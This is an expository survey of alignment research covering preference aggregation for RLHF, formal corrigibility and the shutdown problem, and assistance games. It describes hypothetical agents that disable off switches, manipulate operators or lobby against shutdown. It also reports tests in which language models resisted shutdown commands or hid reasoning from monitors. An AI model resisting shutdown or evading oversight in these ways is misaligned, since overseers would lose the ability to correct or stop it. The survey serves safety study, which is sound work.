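Under the axioms, a reversed preference counts as a failure whether it makes people much worse off or hardly affects them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, instead measure how much worse off people are. They assume that each person assigns each answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by the logistic rule. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average utility that was possible.

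Let s be one divided by the temperature, so that people make fewer errors when s is larger. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

even with unlimited people. This is 1.08 when s is 1, 2.5 when s is 5 and 5.0 when s is 10. As with a single person's preferences, errors carry information about how strongly people feel. If nobody ever errs, there is no limit to how bad the result can be.

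An example with s = 5 shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. When the special answer is compared with another, the minority nearly always picks it and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. Every other answer also wins about half, so the pooled comparisons barely distinguish the special answer from the others, even though its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is only 0.08.

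Nash learning from human feedback, proposed by Rémi Munos and colleagues, achieves the best possible guarantee. It treats alignment as a game between two policies, where each wins by giving answers that people prefer to the other's, and it doesn't assign scores to answers. No other policy wins more than half of its comparisons against the equilibrium policy. For a single prompt, this is an old voting rule called maximal lotteries. In the example with 51% and 49%, it always gives A. For the 23 voters whose majorities form a cycle, it gives A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%.

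The guarantee holds because even the policy with the highest average utility can't beat the equilibrium policy in a vote, and this limits how much better it can be. For large s, the bounds are approximately:

| Method | Distortion if the policy can change freely | Distortion if it must stay near the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method with one comparison per person | At least s/2 | At least s/2 |
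| Nash learning | s/2 | s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between s and s²/4 | Can grow exponentially with s |

In the bottom right case, distortion can even be unlimited if developers pair up answers in a skewed way. The exponential case comes from an example with three answers and s = 10. Almost everybody values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while one person in 5,000 values only B, at 1. Nearly all comparisons involve C, which almost always wins. B's few wins come from the people who value it, and they slightly outnumber A's wins, so B gets a higher reward than A. If the reference model almost never gives C and the limit keeps it that way, RLHF chooses B, although A is worth 500 times as much on average.

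This happens only if C appears in the comparisons more than 20,000 times as often as A or B and the reference model hardly ever produces it. Developers often compare answers that the model itself produced, which makes such a mismatch less likely. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the reference model. Their bounds are a good argument for using Nash learning to guard against the worst case, but they don't show that it gives better results on typical data.

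### Where annotation differs from an election

Developers collect preferences from hired annotators, whereas an election normally lets everyone affected by the result vote. Mishra notes that about half of the annotators for one OpenAI model were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. Relying on annotators weakens every guarantee above, because a rule that respects their unanimous preference may not respect the preferences of people who weren't asked. Developers can reduce the problem by sampling annotators from the whole population, but Arrow's impossibility theorem still applies. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) proves a similar impossibility for rules that use only a sample of voters and issues.

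Each annotator also judges only a few pairs of answers, whereas voters in the classical theory rank all the candidates. This causes much of the loss in the distortion bounds, and asking each person slightly more can help. In the example with the special answer, suppose each person compares one answer with two others. The special answer wins both comparisons 31% of the time, because the same people keep choosing it, while an ordinary answer wins both 25% of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, in models where preferences depend on a few known features, two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. The extra comparison helps only if the voting rule uses the link between a person's two choices. Borda count and maximal lotteries do not, so their distortion stays at least as high as before.

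An election also has a short list of candidates, while a chatbot has a practically unlimited number of possible answers, many of them closely related. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits this observation to earlier work by Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig. The mismatch makes some results from voting theory worse, since near-copies are common and a reward model has to judge answers that nobody compared. But relations between answers can also make Arrow's theorem less of an obstacle, because the theorem requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings. For example, if answers differ only in length and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length, majority preferences can't form a cycle. *Representative Social Choice* shows that its stronger impossibility theorem holds exactly when the issues have a certain kind of cyclic structure.

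The largest difference is that a chatbot doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. If half of users want only A and half want only B, any fixed mixture gives an average utility of one half, while a model that knows who is asking can reach 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a version of Nash learning that uses people's membership of overlapping groups, such as age groups. With enough data, this version achieves the best possible distortion bound for every group at once. It can do much better when the members of a group agree, but no better in the worst case if group membership reveals nothing about preferences.

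They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The figures are the distortion for whichever of six groups did worst:

| Method | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Nash learning with groups | 1.08 |
| Serving a coffee at random | 1.12 |
| Ordinary Nash learning | 1.28 |

Ordinary Nash learning raised the population's average utility but left several groups worse off than random service would have. The test provides little evidence about chatbots because it used only four options and simulated comparisons. But a second test, in which a language model rated six answers to a question, showed a similar advantage over ordinary Nash learning (1.07 against 1.36).

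A model that doesn't know who is asking can offer several answers and let the user choose. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) prove that a model offering k answers can guarantee that, with probability at least k/(k + 1), a random user likes one of them at least as much as any rival model's single answer. That is 67% for two answers and 90% for nine, and no method can guarantee more in general. Ordinary Nash learning may not benefit from the extra answers. In the example with 51% and 49%, all nine samples from its policy are A, though nearly half of users prefer B. Cai and Zheng instead train the model in a game with k + 1 players that rewards it for covering different tastes.

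These methods work best when an answer affects only the person who receives it. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes an AI that serves its operator's goals from one that also takes account of everybody else it affects. If a user wants help writing an advertisement that would deceive other people, giving each user their preferred answer doesn't settle the disagreement between that user and the people who would be deceived. Developers then need one policy for everybody, and they can't avoid choosing a voting rule.

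## Corrigibility as utility indifference

Developers may choose the wrong goal for a machine, whatever method they use, and will then want to change the goal or switch the machine off. Almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to prevent either. A robot that maximizes the number of parcels it delivers will deliver none after a shutdown, so it scores higher if it disables its off switch first, even if its goal doesn't include its own survival.

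Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an agent corrigible if it meets four conditions. It tolerates or assists correction, and it does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It also keeps the programmers able to correct it as it changes itself and builds other agents. To study part of this exactly, they posed the shutdown problem. An agent has a normal utility function U_N, which assigns a value to each outcome and may contain mistakes. A second utility function, U_S, rewards a safe shutdown. The problem is to combine the two into one utility function that meets five desiderata:

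1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get others to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

The third desideratum matters because an agent that gains from a shutdown but cannot reach the button might do something harmful to make people press it.

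Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to disable the button or deceive the programmers. They object to subtracting points for these actions because the agent would still gain from any interference that the penalties fail to describe, so it would have a reason to search for some. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

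### A term that balances the two outcomes

Suppose an agent assigns utility 100 to running and 1 to being shut down, and people will press its shutdown button with probability 0.5. Disabling the button reduces its utility by 2. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5. Disabling the button gives it 100 − 2 = 98, so it does that.

Raising the reward for shutdown removes the agent's incentive to interfere with the button only if the reward falls within a certain range. If causing a press also lowers the agent's utility by 2, that range is 96 to 104. Below 96 the agent disables the button, and above 104 it causes a press. The range narrows towards 100 as the utility lost by interfering shrinks, and it moves whenever the agent's prospects change. If the agent wins a lottery that makes running worth 200, a shutdown reward of 100 is far too low.

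Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed calculating the reward from the agent's own expectations. He imagined an AI wired to explosives, with a person ready to detonate them at the first sign of defection. Nobody understands this AI's utility function well enough to choose the right value for its destruction, but a simple correction can make the AI indifferent to the explosion anyway. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the combined utility is

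U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

Here a is the action the agent takes before it learns whether there is a press, and E is the expected value given the conditions after the bar. The first term of f adds the value the agent would have expected from running, and the second subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. In the example, f is 100 − 1 = 99, which makes a press worth 1 + 99 = 100, the same as running.

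| | Leave the button alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Without the term | 50.5 | 98 |
| With the term | 100 | 98 |

After someone presses the button, f is a fixed number that no longer affects the agent's choice, so the agent maximizes U_S and shuts down. Soares and colleagues prove that, before a press, it acts exactly like an agent that maximizes U_N and believes nobody will press the button. It therefore meets the first desideratum and, in this sense, the fifth. It will also not spend resources just to make a press more or less likely.

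### Repairs and successors

An indifferent agent also has no incentive to keep the button working. If the button breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 1, the agent gets 99 from repairing it and 100 from leaving it broken. If the button contains a part that would add 1 to the value of the agent's work, the agent gets 101 from taking the button apart.

The agent fails the fourth desideratum for the same reason. Suppose it is writing software to control the cranes on a building site, and making them stop safely on a shutdown command would lower the value of normal operation from 100 to 99. Without the safe stop, a shutdown would leave the cranes swinging, which U_S values at −1,000. The term f is then 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, so a shutdown is still worth −1,000 + 1,100 = 100. With the safe stop, both outcomes are worth 99. The agent therefore leaves it out, because f fully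 offsets the damage.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, describes the indifference term as an equal and opposite reaction in *AI Alignment*, a talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The term cancels any change the agent makes to the value of being shut down. The agent may as well disconnect the button, since it behaves as if the button did nothing.

Part of the difficulty comes from the desiderata themselves. A strict maximizer of U_N would never use resources to give a successor an off switch, so the fourth and fifth desiderata conflict until someone specifies how much the agent should devote to one. Soares and colleagues point out that this amount shouldn't be unlimited, because the agent could then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down. U_S is also hard to write. If a shutdown command arrives halfway through a construction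 job, stopping every machine at once might endanger people nearby, while dismantling the building safely might keep parts of the agent running for days.

### Conditional and causal indifference

The first part of f is a conditional expectation, the value the agent would expect if it learned that the button had not been pressed. The absence of a press can be evidence about other events, and the agent can arrange for it to be evidence of good ones. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The absence of a press then implies heads, so the formula gives this plan a value of 10, and the agent builds the arm.

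Without changing how the coin lands, the arm ensures that the agent shuts down after bad luck, which violates the third desideratum. An agent like this might take wild gambles and have itself shut down in all but the best outcomes. If people tend to press the button when the agent gets what it considers good news, the agent also gains from changing that tendency, which violates the second desideratum.

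Treating the probability of a press as fixed does not solve this. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia article on these methods, describes an agent that always gives a weight of 75% to running and 25% to shutdown. The agent would buy a lottery ticket and commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, as if this commitment gave the ticket a 75% chance of winning.

Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered requiring the fixed weight to match the real probability of a press, but sometimes no weight does. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. If the agent gives a press a weight of 10%, pressing the button only if the asteroid hits seems to cut the risk to 10%, but this plan makes the real probability of a press 99%. At a weight of 99%, pressing only if the asteroid misses seems better, but that makes the real probability 1%. At a weight of 1%, the first plan seems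 better again.

A causal version is based on what would happen if something outside the agent's control set the button's state. The post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* does this with a hidden three-sided die. One very rare result triggers a mechanism that keeps the button up whatever anyone does, and another equally rare result triggers one that pushes it down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent's utility counts only the two rare cases, when it cannot affect the button. The arm is useless to this agent because the coin is still as likely to land tails as heads when the mechanism holds the button up. This is close to Armstrong's original proposal, which used an event the AI could not influence, such as a quantum measurement.

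The causal version goes wrong because the agent ignores nearly everything that will happen. Suppose an operator is reaching for the button and will almost certainly press it. A ticket that pays $1 if the button stays up is then worth about 1 cent, but the agent would pay up to 50 cents for it. This is because, in the cases the agent counts, the operator's intention makes no difference and the button stays up half the time.

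The other problem in the post is more dangerous. In some cases where the mechanism holds the button up, operators will press it, see it fail, and try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. These cases make up much of what the agent cares about, so it gains from ensuring in advance that operators won't fight back, for example by manipulating them.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses a different counterfactual. Its example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to people who wear one. The robot gains a point for each sale and loses a point if a human check of 1% of guests finds that it made a mistake. Giving everybody a wristband earns it 0.99 points per guest, while honestly judging guests by their appearance earns about 0.50. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead make the reward for a drink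 depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot cannot influence this, so it has no reason to hand out extra wristbands. Applied to shutdown, however, such a rule would make the agent respond to what people would have decided in a hypothetical case, although the button is meant to give them control over what actually happens.

### Correction terms for agents that can change themselves

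*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) calculates the correction when the button is pressed, as the value of continuing with the old goal from that situation minus the value of continuing with the new one. If a coin has already landed tails, the correction reflects this, so the agent gains nothing by arranging for the button to be pressed when it has bad luck.

Holtman tested the method on a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. At first the agent gets 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. If the agent does not lobby, people press a button after the sixth step that changes the reward for a petrol car to −2. In each step the agent can build 10 cars, or build 9 and use the remaining capacity to lobby people to press earlier or later. Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect, and if its lobbying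 was powerful enough, people never pressed the button. With the correction, it did not lobby.

The correction is useful only if the agent keeps it. Armstrong and O'Rourke warned that such corrections are unstable, since an agent that deleted one would neither gain nor lose reward. Soares and colleagues modelled the utility function as outside the world, where nothing could alter it. Holtman puts it inside the world, so the agent can foresee that a changed version of itself would pursue something else and score worse by its current utility function. Holtman proves that in many environments this gives the agent a reason to protect the correction, and concludes that the agent meets all five desiderata.

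This reason can be outweighed. In one simulation, an outsider offered the agent extra petrol cars if it removed its correction. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. With a penalty of 10,000 points for changing its reward function, it refused until the offer reached 5,006 cars. In another simulation, the agent disabled or pressed the button when doing so raised production by 1%. Designers therefore have to ensure that interfering with the button always leaves the agent worse off. Holtman thinks this is usually not difficult, because they can build the machine and its button accordingly.

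Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) extends the method to goals that people change repeatedly through an input terminal. The agent always acts as if its current goal were permanent, but it has no incentive to influence the next change. The agent doesn't protect people from their own mistakes, so if they switch the factory to electric cars because of global warming and later switch it back, it does not interfere.

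Despite the earlier claim about the five desiderata, the 2020 paper lists several concerns from the literature. The agent might take the terminal apart for spare parts, build subagents without a stop button, or dismantle equipment that its current goal doesn't need but its next one might. Extra safety layers can reduce some of these risks. Holtman acknowledges that an agent can therefore satisfy a formal version of the desiderata and still be less corrigible than people would like.

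### Ranked utilities

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that the trouble comes from merging every aim into one reward. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can make an agent that maximizes the discounted sum of that reward meet all five desiderata in every environment with three features: shutting down gives zero reward forever, another action tampers with the reward and replaces it with a constant more than twice as high as any ordinary reward, and some states that people consider catastrophic receive a slightly positive reward.

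The proposed alternative has five separate utilities, in order of priority:

1. Deference: the agent waits for a person's decision.
2. Access: it keeps the off switch working.
3. Truthfulness: everything it says is true.
4. Caution: it avoids closing off future options.
5. Usefulness: it does its task.

The agent adds these utilities up with weights large enough that lower priorities cannot outweigh higher ones. Suppose the task's value lies between −1 and 1 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Waiting scores 1 for deference and acting without permission scores −1, so waiting gains 20 points over acting. Acting could gain at most 19 points, with 12 for truthfulness, 5 for caution and 2 for usefulness. Waiting also leaves the switch working, so it loses no points on the second utility.

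Nayebi proves that an agent with suitable weights meets every desideratum except the fourth in a single round of a version of the off-switch game. In this version, the agent can act, wait for a person or switch itself off. A further theorem covers longer periods and agents that create copies of themselves, and bounds the probability of a violation when the agent has learned the utilities only approximately.

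The weighted sum is still a single number, so the no-go result can't show that single numbers are the problem. The single-round game avoids the result partly because it has no action that tampers with the reward, and partly because the utilities reward waiting directly instead of only rewarding outcomes. The drawback is that the agent waits for a person whenever it can. Nayebi also shows that a corrigible agent can do harm on balance, for example if its supervisor makes bad decisions, and that a beneficial agent can resist control.

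Learning the utilities may be the hardest part. For a single round, the probability of failure is at most proportional to the sum of the planning error and the error in the learned utilities, where the error in the utilities is the largest in any possible situation, not the average. Nayebi regards the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning one of collecting enough varied data. But ordinary methods rarely guarantee anything about the largest error, and an agent that maximizes a learned score tends to find situations where the score is wrong.

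### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) first lets the agent refuse any shutdown or change of goal without penalty, so the agent has no reason to give up reward to prevent one in some other way. The transformation then gives the agent a new reward for each action, equal to the long-run value the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused all changes. The agent gets this reward whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts. It maximizes only the immediate reward, which removes the incentive to protect its goal for the sake of later rewards.

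With a bonus of 1, the agent from the first example has these options:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone, refuse shutdown | 100 | 100 |
| Leave the button alone, accept shutdown | 50.5 | 101 |
| Disable the button, refuse shutdown | 98 | 98 |
| Disable the button, accept shutdown | 98 | 99 |

The original goal favours refusing shutdown, while the transformed goal favours leaving the button alone and accepting shutdown. According to Hudson, the transformation meets the first three desiderata and the fifth, and an extension of it addresses the fourth. The transformation works for any goal that does not value its own preservation for its own sake. Hudson proves that until the first request for a change arrives, the agent performs as well as it would have under the original goal.

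Like Holtman's method, this one deters the agent from interfering with the button only if doing so would set back its task. If taking the button apart helped the agent with its task, it would still have reason to do so under the transformed goal. The basic version also gives the agent no reason to repair a broken button. The long-run values have to come from the agent's own predictions of what would happen if it refused every change. Developers would have few chances to check these predictions, because they want the agent never to refuse.

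In Hudson's experiments in simple grid environments, standard training produced agents that resisted changes, and the transformation prevented this. Language models were much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid being detected by a monitor and shut down when their prompts included a version of the transformation. The second result is encouraging, but following a prompt is different from having learned the transformed goal in training.

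### Having no preference about shutdown

As the philosopher Elliott Thornley states the shutdown problem, agents should shut down when somebody presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue their goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates a theorem Thornley proved, which says that an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects with one, and will cause a press if it has the opposite preference. The theorem has six assumptions. Five are general principles of choice, such as transitivity, and the sixth is that the agent cares about the results of interfering with the button but not about the interference itself.

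The theorem does not apply to an indifferent agent, because such an agent prefers neither outcome. But any small change in the value of either outcome can end the indifference, so Armstrong's term needs constant recalculation. Thornley proposes giving agents incomplete preferences instead. For example, someone may have no preference between a week in the mountains and a week in Rome, and still have none after the hotel in Rome becomes $5 cheaper, whereas someone who had been exactly indifferent would now prefer Rome.

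Under this proposal, developers would train an agent to have preferences only between courses of events in which it shuts down at the same time. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, the agent then maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is. Suppose that interfering with the button lowers utility by 2 and reduces the probability of an early shutdown from 50% to 1%. An agent that gives early and late shutdown equal weight, whatever their probabilities, values leaving the button alone at (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5 and interfering at (98 − 1)/2 = 48.5, so it leaves the button alone.

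Hudson objects that an agent that ignores probabilities would treat a tiny chance of continuing to run after a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed, and that the method can reduce performance. The agent also still judges each length of a course of events by what it would expect given that length. If a lottery ticket pays out only to agents that keep running, committing to shut down after a loss makes the longer courses of events look better, as in Arbital's example.

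### A narrower problem

Thorstad asks how much of the shutdown problem matters for the claim that AI threatens humanity's existence. He argues that, for this claim, it is enough to consider agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. These agents should shut down when asked, should not prevent people from asking, and should otherwise be competent. He drops the requirement that agents not cause their own shutdown, since it may be good if a dangerous agent gets people to switch it off.

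The usual argument for shutdown resistance is weaker in this narrower setting. Staying on helps with most goals, but an agent may have several goals at once, and a catastrophe would defeat many of them. For example, an agent meant to increase a company's sales would fail if humans went extinct. Thorstad concludes that the argument needs further assumptions about which goals agents have and how they weigh them. He also argues that the technical solutions proposed so far greatly reduce performance, which may not be worth it if the problem is smaller than people thought.

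He adds that preferences can depend on requests. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when asked. This is a good reply to the idea that an agent with a goal must always refuse to stop. It helps less with the second desideratum, because a dog that expects to hear "drop it" might learn to eat out of sight.

The narrower problem is also hard to design for. Developers cannot list every catastrophic circumstance in advance, and an agent with a mistaken goal might not recognise one. So developers would probably have to build agents that accept shutdown in ordinary circumstances too.

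### Shutdown tests

Thorstad describes a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who asked thirteen models to solve mathematics problems. Partway through, they told the models that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When told to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs, o3 in 2% and Grok 4 in 72%. When told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, Grok 4 resisted in 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared.

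*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models respond to shutdown requests inserted into recordings of AI agents at work. It used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources, with six different requests at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to verify whether a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (programming tasks), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4% on recorded sessions with software developers.

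The researchers also ran tests without the signature check. In some of these, they planted a shutdown request in a file or database result that the model read during its task, so the right response was to carry on. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped on planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
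| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

### Whether current models fit the formalism

Current language models are not built around an explicit utility function, so developers have nowhere to insert Armstrong's term. Yudkowsky argues that utility functions are still worth studying because sufficiently advanced agents will behave as if they had one. An agent that prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose will keep paying for taxi rides in a circle. Training that removes such mistakes should make an agent behave more as if it were maximizing some utility function. If so, the formalism may describe future AI systems better than current ones.

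The tests fit the theory only in part. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, models that failed to stop on Terminal-Bench 2 explained in 22% of cases that the task came first, which is roughly what the theory predicts. But a single added instruction almost eliminated resistance in two of the models that Schlatter and colleagues tested. An agent with a fixed utility function for solving problems would not change its behaviour so easily. The instructions may be better understood as part of what sets the model's goal, in which case behaviour caused by unclear instructions can look like resistance.

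The most common explanation on Terminal-Bench 2, at 39%, was that the request seemed suspicious. The 2015 model does not include this doubt, because its agent observes whether the button has been pressed, while a real agent has to decide whether a message counts as a press. An agent that met all five desiderata could still shut down for anyone who successfully imitated its operator.

The idea of indifference also applies to how a model learns. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied whether agents that learn by trial and error come to avoid interruptions. According to Arbital, this depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates the value of a situation from the best action available there, so interruptions do not lower the estimate. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses what actually happened, so an agent trained with it can learn to avoid situations that lead to interruptions, unless its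 designers modify the algorithm.

Language models trained with reinforcement learning also usually learn from what actually happened. If interruptions lower a model's score, it may learn to avoid them. Leaving interrupted runs out of training to prevent this can recreate the problem with the coin and the arm. If training compares each remaining run with the average of the others, it favours whatever raises the average score of uninterrupted runs. A model could raise that average by getting itself interrupted whenever a task was going badly.

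## Deference as a cooperative game with a hidden goal

Utility indifference removes an agent's reason to resist being switched off, but gives it no reason to keep the off switch working. An assistance game can provide that reason, because the agent must satisfy a person's goal without fully knowing what it is. A person who reaches for the switch therefore gives the agent useful information about that goal.

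*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the game. A person and a machine act in the same Markov decision process. At the start, a goal is drawn at random with probabilities that both players know, but only the person sees the result. At every step both players get the same reward, which depends on the state, both actions and the goal. In an assistance game, the machine earns reward by getting coffee for a person who wants it, whereas a machine that copied the person's reward function would try to get coffee for itself.

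In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while a machine watches, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Somebody working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, but the machine would infer a clear preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. Making one of each is worth only 1.00, but it leads the machine to make 50 of each, worth 50. In the best solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Methods that learn rewards from behaviour usually assume that people act as if nobody were watching, but here the person does better by considering how the machine will respond.

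### One planner for two players

Cooperation problems are extremely hard in general when agents have different private information, because each agent may have to reason about everything the others could have seen. In an assistance game, only the goal is private, and the person knows it from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to reduce the game to a problem with a single planner.

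The planner sees only what both players see, so it doesn't see the goal. At each step it gives the machine an action and the person a rule that lists an action for every possible goal, such as "if you want soup, chop tomatoes; if you want a sandwich, wait". The person takes the action listed for the real goal, and the planner uses that action to update its probabilities for the goals. The planner's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent acts without seeing the whole state. Its hidden states are all pairs of a world state and a goal. For every pair of policies in the game, the planner has a policy that earns the same expected reward, so the reduction is exact. The reduction also shows that the machine can play optimally while remembering only the current state and its probabilities for the goals.

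The drawback is the number of rules. With 5 actions and 10 possible goals, there are 5¹⁰ rules (about 9.8 million), and an eleventh goal would multiply this by five. The planner also has to combine every rule with every action the machine could take.

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed the rules from the search. Planning methods of this kind work backwards from the last step, so each plan they consider for the machine already specifies how it would respond to each human action. The person knows the goal, so the planner can work out the best human action for each goal separately. In the example, this means comparing 5 actions for each of 10 goals, or 50 values per plan.

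They tested this on a cooking task in which the machine doesn't know which recipe the person wants. With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the task with six in 0.3 seconds. The new method also doesn't require the person to be perfectly rational. It works with any known rule that links the values of actions to the person's choices, including the logistic choice rule.

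The remaining planning problem is hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how well efficient algorithms can do in a simpler game, where each round consists of one human action and one reply. The assistant's strategy is then a set of pairs that matches each human action with a reply, and the person chooses whichever pair best suits the current goal. Adding a pair to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the same pairs. Functions with this property are called submodular, and computer scientists have good methods for maximizing them approximately.

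Ananthakrishnan and colleagues reduce the game to this problem and so obtain efficient algorithms that earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reward, minus a per-round shortfall that shrinks towards zero. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which few complexity theorists believe. This limit applies to the worst case, so many games may be easier.

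### Agreeing on a strategy beforehand

The planner's solution specifies what both the person and the machine should do. It gives the best result the two can achieve if they coordinate perfectly before the person learns the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the assumption that someone could program both players this way "clearly infeasible in reality", though they think the solution might help train people to be better teachers.

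*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a block-building example to show why coordination matters. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs two blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. The robot thinks there is a 20% chance the person wants the wide shape.

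Suppose the person wants the wide shape and places a block at the side. A literal robot, which assumes that people act as if they were alone, calculates that someone who wanted the tall shape would have placed a block there half the time. Its probability for the wide shape rises only to 33%, so it puts its block on top. If the person starts with a block on top, the robot also completes the tall shape. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below a third, the person has no way to get it.

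A pragmatic robot instead asks what a person would do who anticipated the literal robot's response. Such a person would ask for the tall shape by placing a block on top, which leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever it assigns each goal its own signals and signalling costs the person nothing. The calculation is fast, but it works only if the person uses the same signals. If 20% of people want the wide shape, the robots build the wrong one this often:

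| | Person acts as if alone | Person signals |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 20% | 20% |
| Pragmatic robot | 40% | 0% |

The pragmatic robot does worse with people who don't know the signals, because half of those who want the tall shape place their block at the side. Its advantage is that people who learn the signals can get either shape.

Malik and colleagues found a similar dependence in simulations of the cooking task. When the simulated person chose actions that taught the machine, the pair made the right recipe more than 90% of the time. When the person acted as if alone, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time if the person was rational and 40% if not. A very preliminary pilot study suggested that real people also choose actions that teach the machine.

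The algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the two players learn to coordinate through repeated play, but learning is slow unless they agree on a code beforehand. Cutting the shortfall per round to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds with a code and roughly 10,000 times as many without one. The person also has to follow an algorithm that repeatedly calculates a joint strategy and plays the human half of it, which real people would do only approximately at best. The guarantees also assume that the sequence of goals is fixed in advance, so they don't cover an assistant whose behaviour changes what people want.

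### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues apply the idea to shutdown. A machine is considering an action, and the person knows the action's value, U, but the machine does not. The machine can act at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

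A rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Without the person, the machine's best option is worth either the average of U or 0, whichever is larger. Waiting is never worth less than this, and it is worth strictly more if the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative. This is an instance of the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Here the information is the person's choice, which shows whether U is positive.

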